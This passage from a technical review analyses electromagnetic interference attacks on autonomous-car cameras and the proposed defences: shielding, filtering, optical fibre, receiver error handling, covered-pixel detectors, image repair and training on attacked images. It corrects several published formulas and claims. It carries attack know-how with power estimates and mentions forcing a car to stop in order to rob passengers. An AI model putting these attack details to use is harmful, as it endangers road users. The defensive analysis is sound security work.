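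The two views differ partly because those who stress the danger mostly describe what could happen once interference reaches the camera, while the survey's caution is about how hard it is to get it there. The car's movement severely limits a roadside transmitter, but a device attached to the car travels with the camera, so the attacker's main problem is getting to the car beforehand.

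## Detecting, blocking and repairing the interference

Engineers can try to keep radio energy out of a camera's wiring, limit the damage to the data, detect the attack or make the recognition software less sensitive to it. Few of these measures have good experimental support. Jiang, Long and colleagues count more than 70 papers on electromagnetic attacks published between 2013 and 2025, most of which mention defences only briefly. They warn that listing untested defences at the end of an attack paper may do more harm than good, because it makes the problem look solved.

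For example, *GlitchHiker*, which shares its first author with the survey, calls shielding the most effective countermeasure but gives no measurements of a better shield. It also acknowledges that the shielding in the commercial cameras it tested worked less well than expected.

### Keeping the energy out

A metal shield reflects or absorbs part of the incoming wave. A 40-decibel shield cuts the wave's power to one ten-thousandth and the voltage it induces in a wire to one hundredth. Jiang, Long and colleagues still rate shielding as a defence of low robustness, because an attacker can overcome a 40-decibel shield by transmitting 10,000 times as much power.

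That rating is too pessimistic for a car, because the attacker is limited mainly by power. A hidden device that needs 3 watts against an exposed camera would need 30 kilowatts against a shielded one, far more than a small battery can supply. The roadside transmitter, roughly estimated earlier to need 13 kilowatts against an exposed camera, would need 130 megawatts.

Achieving 40 decibels of shielding on a finished camera is harder. The housing needs openings for the lens and the cable, and Zhang, Cheung and colleagues point out that such openings weaken a shield. An attacker who can touch the car can put a transmitter beside the weakest spot. Engineers should measure the assembled camera with its connector and cable, because the shielding value of the metal alone is a poor guide to how much interference gets through the gaps.

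Filters are less promising. A low-pass filter removes frequencies above those a circuit needs, which works well for a thermometer because its reading changes slowly. A camera link carries hundreds of millions of bits per second or more, so a filter that passes the image data also passes interference at lower frequencies. Even with a very good filter, the short piece of wire after it can pick up a signal. The survey lists no study that tested filters as a defence against these attacks.

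The survey rates optical fibre highest because light in a fibre is immune to radio interference. Replacing a car's long camera cable with fibre would remove the largest accidental antenna, but the redesign would be expensive. The camera would also still need a metal power wire and short copper tracks between the sensor and the chip that converts its data to light. The survey cites the same single defence study as its experimental evidence for fibre, shielding and differential signalling.

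Some measures make an attack harder to control but don't stop random stripes. If a camera varied the start of each frame slightly and unpredictably, an attacker couldn't hold a stripe over a chosen car. Shielding the camera's radio emissions would have a similar effect, because attackers use them for timing. Jiang, Long and colleagues rate both approaches as moderately robust, noting that attackers have synchronised with some pseudo-random patterns.

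### Keeping the remaining rows in place

Most of the damage in a striped picture occurs because the receiver closes the gap left by a lost row. If it left the gap open, the damage would stay in one row.

In the earlier example, where row 2 was lost, row 3 would then stay in place 3 and keep its colours. Because the buffer is not cleared, place 2 would still contain row 2 of an earlier frame, which has the right colours and is usually only a fraction of a second out of date.

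Fifteen stripes require about 30 lost rows, out of 1,944 in a full-resolution picture from the Raspberry Pi camera. The other 98.5% of the rows arrive intact, but closing the gaps left by the lost rows gives false colours to nearly half the picture if the stripes fall at random. Leaving the gaps open would avoid almost all of this false colour.

To do this, the receiver has to identify which rows are missing. If interference damages only the pixel values, the receiver still gets a packet and can count it. If interference destroys the packet's header, the receiver may miss the row, which makes its count wrong from then on. Numbering the rows solves this problem if the receiver checks their order, as Microchip's does.

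Jiang, Ji and colleagues urge manufacturers to follow the error-handling recommendations of the MIPI Alliance, the industry group behind the camera link standard. They believe this would prevent the attack, but did not test it. A long burst of interference could still leave a gap in the image a hundred rows high, and filling it with rows from an earlier frame might show a pedestrian where they were a moment ago. The receiver should therefore send a list of the missing rows with the image.

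Discarding the whole frame is simpler, and some automotive chips stop or shorten a damaged frame by default. Discarding works well if only a few frames are affected. In *GlitchHiker*, however, strong enough interference corrupted more than 95% of the pictures. At 30 frames per second, a car that discarded 95% of its frames would have 1.5 usable pictures per second and would travel about 9 metres between them at 50 km/h. The attacker could no longer show the car false colours but would have nearly blinded the camera.

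A better rule would keep frames with a few marked gaps and discard those with many. Some existing error reports are too coarse for this. Microchip's *Data ID Monitors* describes a flag that the receiver sets at the end of a frame if at least one packet failed its checksum, so one damaged row produces the same flag as a thousand. AMD's *ECC/CRC Forwarding* (2026) describes a receiver that passes the sensor's checksums to later circuits, which can repeat the check. It warns that the forwarded values can be inaccurate after some faults, such as a full buffer or a packet shorter than its header states.

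A sudden rise in the number of damaged rows can also serve as an alarm with almost no overhead, since it points to interference or a failing connector. This check won't detect the coloured bands that Zhang, Wang and colleagues produced, because they cause no errors on the link.

### Using covered pixels as an alarm

Optically black pixels are shielded from light, so their readings should stay low and steady whatever the scene, and a sudden change suggests interference. Ordinary pixels are less useful for detection because software can't easily distinguish the effect of interference from that of a bright light, such as a street lamp.

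Zhang, Yang and colleagues turned this idea into a detector in 2026. They write the value of a covered pixel as K. Without an attack, K = n, where n is random noise, and N(x) is the probability that the noise is no greater than x. The detector raises an alarm if K is above a threshold θ, which they define as

θ = N⁻¹(ε)

for a small tolerance ε. As printed, this formula puts the threshold at the wrong end of the noise. With ε = 0.01, about 99% of normal readings would exceed θ and set off the alarm. The rule makes sense if ε is the acceptable share of false alarms and θ = N⁻¹(1 − ε). For noise that follows a bell curve with a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 1.5, close to the measured values, a tolerance of 1% then gives a threshold of 19.5.

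If an attack adds δ to the pixel, it escapes detection when n + δ is still no greater than θ. The probability of this is N(θ − δ) for one row. For an attack that changes r rows, the researchers give the probability of escaping as

(N(θ − δ))ʳ

on the assumption that the rows are roughly independent. With a threshold of 19.5 and an added value of 2, the chance is 84% for one row, 71% for two and about 0.5% for 30. The researchers conclude that an attacker who changes many rows has a negligible chance of escaping.

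False alarms also compound across rows. If each row has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a normal frame of 1,944 rows will almost certainly trigger at least one. Limiting false alarms to 2.7% of frames requires a chance per row of about 1 in 71,000, which raises the threshold to 22.3. At that threshold, an attack that adds 2 to each of 30 rows escapes detection about 94% of the time instead of 0.5%.

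Strong interference is much easier to detect because it can raise some covered pixels by hundreds of units. The formula supports the detector against such attacks, but it isn't the "provable security guarantee" the paper claims. The guarantee depends on the noise, the threshold and the independence of the rows.

When a receiver discards a row, it also discards that row's covered pixels, because they travel in the same packet. The detector then works only if the interference also changes rows that the receiver keeps. Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue that it does, because the sensor is already exposing the next row while it reads out the current one. However, their shortest interference lasted a fifth of a frame, so they did not test whether the detector notices a burst that affects only a few rows.

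### What the experiments found

The researchers tested the detector on four CMOS sensors connected to a Raspberry Pi. Manufacturers rarely give users access to the built-in black pixels, so the researchers covered ordinary pixels with opaque material and used their raw values. For each frame, they calculated the standard deviation of those values, a measure of their spread. Across the experiments, the standard deviation averaged 1.5 in normal frames and 40.4 in attacked ones.

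| Sensor | Covered columns | Alarm threshold | AUC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 16 | 3.026 | 0.996 | 2.7% |
| IMX219 | 16 | 4.596 | 0.980 | 4.2% |
| IMX708 | 4 | 5.829 | 0.992 | 0.9% |
| IMX378 | 4 | 4.729 | 0.991 | 1.2% |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The equal error rate is the share of attacked frames the detector misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same share of normal frames. With the OV5647, this rate is 2.7%.

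These are strong results for such a simple method. It takes 0.000135 seconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi, about 0.4% of the time available at 30 frames per second. The researchers also tried a neural network, which made no errors but took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per frame. They cut 100 narrow slices from each of 90 pictures and divided the slices between training and testing, so slices of the same picture could appear in both. The perfect score may therefore overstate the network's accuracy.

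The simple detector is less accurate when it uses fewer pixels. In a version that compared individual values with a threshold, the equal error rate rose from 2.5% with 16 columns to 10.8% with one. It rose to 18.8% with 16 columns but only three or four rows per frame.

That version could also be sensitive to defective pixels. Its threshold was 21.69, but the brightest covered pixel in a normal picture averaged about 50 across the experiments, so one such pixel in the monitored columns could set off the alarm in every frame. Engineers would have to identify and exclude these pixels, or use the standard deviation, which depends less on any single pixel.

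Covering ordinary pixels is a reasonable substitute for using the built-in black pixels because both have the same structure. But some sensors may use their black pixels internally and never send the readings over the cable. Interference on the cable couldn't change those readings, so the detector might miss an attack that it caught in the laboratory. Zhang, Yang and colleagues propose adding the detector to the ISP's firmware or giving system builders access to the readings. They report that an unnamed leading sensor manufacturer and an unnamed vendor in Asia confirmed that this is feasible.

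The tests covered sensor temperatures from 14 to 50 °C, and the normal readings barely changed. A camera behind a windscreen can get hotter than that in summer and much colder in winter. The researchers don't list exposure time or amplifier gain among the settings they varied. Cameras increase both at night, which usually adds noise, so a threshold chosen in daylight might cause many false alarms after dark.

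Another method searches the finished picture for stripes and needs no special pixels. Jiang, Ji and colleagues calculated the colour difference between images in six groups, each with 30 normal and 30 attacked pictures. In one group, the difference averaged 1.12 for normal pictures and reached 3.97 under attack. They give no detection or false alarm rate. The colours in a moving car's picture can change without an attack, for example when the car enters a tunnel, so this method would probably be less reliable on the road than the covered pixels.

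### How often the alarm would fail in traffic

Zhang, Yang and colleagues calculate that an attacker has almost no chance of escaping detection for a full second. At 30 frames per second, the detector would have to miss 30 attacked frames in a row. It has a 2.7% chance of missing each one, so they put the probability of missing all 30 at 0.027³⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷.

This calculation assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame, which may not be true of a steady attack. If the transmitter, the cable and the signal stay the same, interference that is too weak to set off the alarm in one frame will probably be too weak in the next. In the extreme case, the detector would always miss 2.7% of attack settings and always catch the rest. An attacker using a random setting would then have a 2.7% chance of escaping detection for the full second.

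The true figure probably lies between these extremes, but the published error rates can't show where. Some of the missed frames may be harmless. At 20 centimetres, neither the covered pixels nor the picture showed any effect. If the researchers counted such frames as attacks, the published error rate makes the detector look worse than it is. They could resolve both questions by reporting how long each attack went undetected and whether it changed what an object detector found.

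False alarms are a more immediate problem because a car is almost never under attack. A camera running at 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If the detector wrongly flags 2.7% of them, it raises about 2,900 false alarms an hour.

Requiring several alarms in a row reduces that number sharply if the errors are independent:

| Consecutive alarms required | False alarms per camera | Time to collect the frames |
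|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2,900 an hour | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 | About 2 an hour | 0.10 seconds |
| 5 | About 1 every 645 hours | 0.17 seconds |

The delay is short, since a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. But even at one false alarm every 645 hours, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis with 13 cameras each, driving ten hours a day, would have about 200 false alarms daily. False alarms may also come in runs, for example while the sensor is hot or the car is passing a powerful radio mast. In that case, waiting for five in a row would help much less.

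Engineers would probably choose a higher threshold than the one in the experiments to reduce false alarms, even though the detector would then miss more attacked frames. The published results don't show how many attacks it would still catch at a false alarm rate of, for example, one in a million frames. The researchers also set each threshold to reach the equal error rate they report, so the error rate on new recordings could be higher. It would be much better to choose the threshold using thousands of hours of black-pixel readings from ordinary driving, day and night.

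The experiments also didn't include an attacker who adjusted the signal to avoid the detector. Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain that they had no automatic way to find the weakest interference that disturbs the picture without triggering the detector, so they varied the conditions systematically. Covered pixels should in principle also respond to the coloured bands described earlier, but this needs a direct test.

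### Repairing the picture

Once software has detected missing rows, it can try to fill them in. In *Anti-ESIA*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues replace each lost pixel with the median of the values in the three-by-three block around it. If the remaining neighbours are 96, 98, 99, 101, 102 and 240, the median is 100. The average would be about 123 because the one very bright pixel raises it.

They tested the method on 495 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection for image classification, using simulated attacks and one transformer model. They removed 10% to 50% of each photograph's rows, with and without the false colours. The false colours accounted for about 74% of the loss in accuracy, and the missing pixels accounted for the rest.

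The repair recovered part of the lost accuracy when a moderate number of rows were missing, but became less effective as more were lost. The paper shows the scores before and after repair only in a chart, without exact values, and doesn't report whether the repair lowers accuracy on normal pictures. If the software repairs only the rows it marks as lost, it should change a normal picture only when it marks rows by mistake.

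The method also requires the positions of the lost rows. The simulation provides them, but the Raspberry Pi's receiver doesn't record them. If the receiver kept every row in place, interpolation would only have to fill thin gaps.

The smallest simulated loss was 10% of the rows, over six times the share that must be lost to produce 15 stripes in a full-resolution picture from the Raspberry Pi camera. Repair might therefore work better on the milder laboratory attacks than these results suggest. But it can't recover an object that lies entirely within the missing rows. If a distant pedestrian is 20 rows high and those 20 rows are lost, the software will fill the gap with road. The planner should receive a record of which parts of a picture are estimates, so that it doesn't treat a repaired stretch of road as empty.

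### Training detectors on simulated attacks

Another approach is to leave the picture as it is and train the detector to cope with stripes. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues took 1,000 pictures from COCO and used 700 for training and 300 for testing. They trained one copy of each detector on normal pictures and another on pictures with simulated stripes. The table gives the mAP50 scores.

| Detector | Original model, normal pictures | Original model, attacked | Trained on normal pictures, attacked | Trained on attacked pictures, attacked |
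|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| YOLOX | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Training on attacked pictures helped all three models, but none regained even half of what it had lost. DETR lost 0.26 under attack and regained 0.11, or 42% of the loss. YOLOX regained 27% and Faster R-CNN 19%.

The 2024 version of the paper describes the result as "recovering up to 91% performance". That figure comes from YOLOX on a stricter score, where the trained model reached 0.43 under attack, or 91% of the original model's 0.47 on normal pictures. But the original model already kept 79% of its performance under attack, so the training added only 12 percentage points.

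The paper does not report how the trained models perform on normal pictures. This is a serious omission because nearly every frame a car's camera captures is normal, so even a small drop in accuracy on these frames could make the car miss more pedestrians than the training helps it detect during rare attacks. There is some reason to expect a drop. Further training on only 700 normal pictures lowered the scores of DETR and YOLOX under attack, which suggests that the small training set made these models less reliable in general. Training on a mixture of normal and attacked pictures might avoid this, but the experiment used only one kind at a time.

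Lost rows move objects up the picture, and the researchers moved the correct boxes to match, which creates another problem. Suppose a car is centred on row 500 and is 100 rows high. If 12 rows are lost above its centre, 4 of them within the car, the new label puts the centre at row 488 and the height at 96. A model that reports this box is scored as fully correct, although the real car hasn't moved. Driving software that estimates distance from an object's height in the picture could then place the car too far away. Keeping the rows in place would avoid this error as well.

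Both the training and the test used simulated stripes. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the improvement would carry over to real attacks. They could find out by running the trained models on the 300 pictures they had already collected from physical attacks.

### What a car should do after an alarm

An alarm shows only that the camera may be unreliable. It doesn't restore the picture, and the car still has to drive. Zhang, Yang and colleagues leave the response to the system that receives the alert, so what follows is reasoning from the car's speed and its other sensors rather than a tested procedure.

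After a single alarm, the car could ignore that frame and rely on its tracker until the next usable one, which Apollo's settings allow for about 0.3 seconds. If the alarm continued, it could stop relying on that camera, use overlapping cameras, lidar and radar, and slow down. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the braking distance from 16 metres to just under 6, so the car can drive safely without seeing as far ahead. It should treat a traffic light that only the affected camera can see as unknown instead of relying on the last colour it saw.

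If the camera doesn't recover, the car will eventually have to pull over. Emergency braking would be a poor default because it endangers the traffic behind. A car that relies on cameras alone has fewer options, particularly if the affected camera provides its only long-range view of the road ahead.

An attacker might also want to force a stop in order to rob a passenger, block a street or take a fleet out of service. They would then only need to set off the alarm, not hide a particular vehicle or position a stripe. In the laboratory, the covered pixels registered interference at less than 2 watts, when the stripes were barely noticeable. A very sensitive detector could therefore let an attacker stop a car with less power than it would take to mislead the car's recognition software.

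The car therefore shouldn't use the covered pixels alone to decide whether to stop. It can also check how many rows are damaged and whether the camera's output still matches that of neighbouring sensors. If the picture is intact and the other sensors confirm it, slowing down and recording the event may be enough.

Stopping immediately can prolong an attack. In the earlier example, a roadside transmitter could reach a passing car along about 19 metres of road. A car that stopped there would remain within range, while one that continued at 20 km/h would leave that range within about 3.5 seconds, provided its other sensors could guide it. A device attached to the car would keep interfering as the car moved, so an alarm that continued over several streets would be a reason to take the car out of traffic and inspect the camera.

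Carmakers could test these responses without a transmitter. The device that General Motors uses to send faulty video could reproduce lost rows and frozen pictures while the rest of the car's software runs normally. Engineers could trigger the interference alarm separately. They would need to measure how safely the car drives without the affected camera and how often false alarms make it stop.
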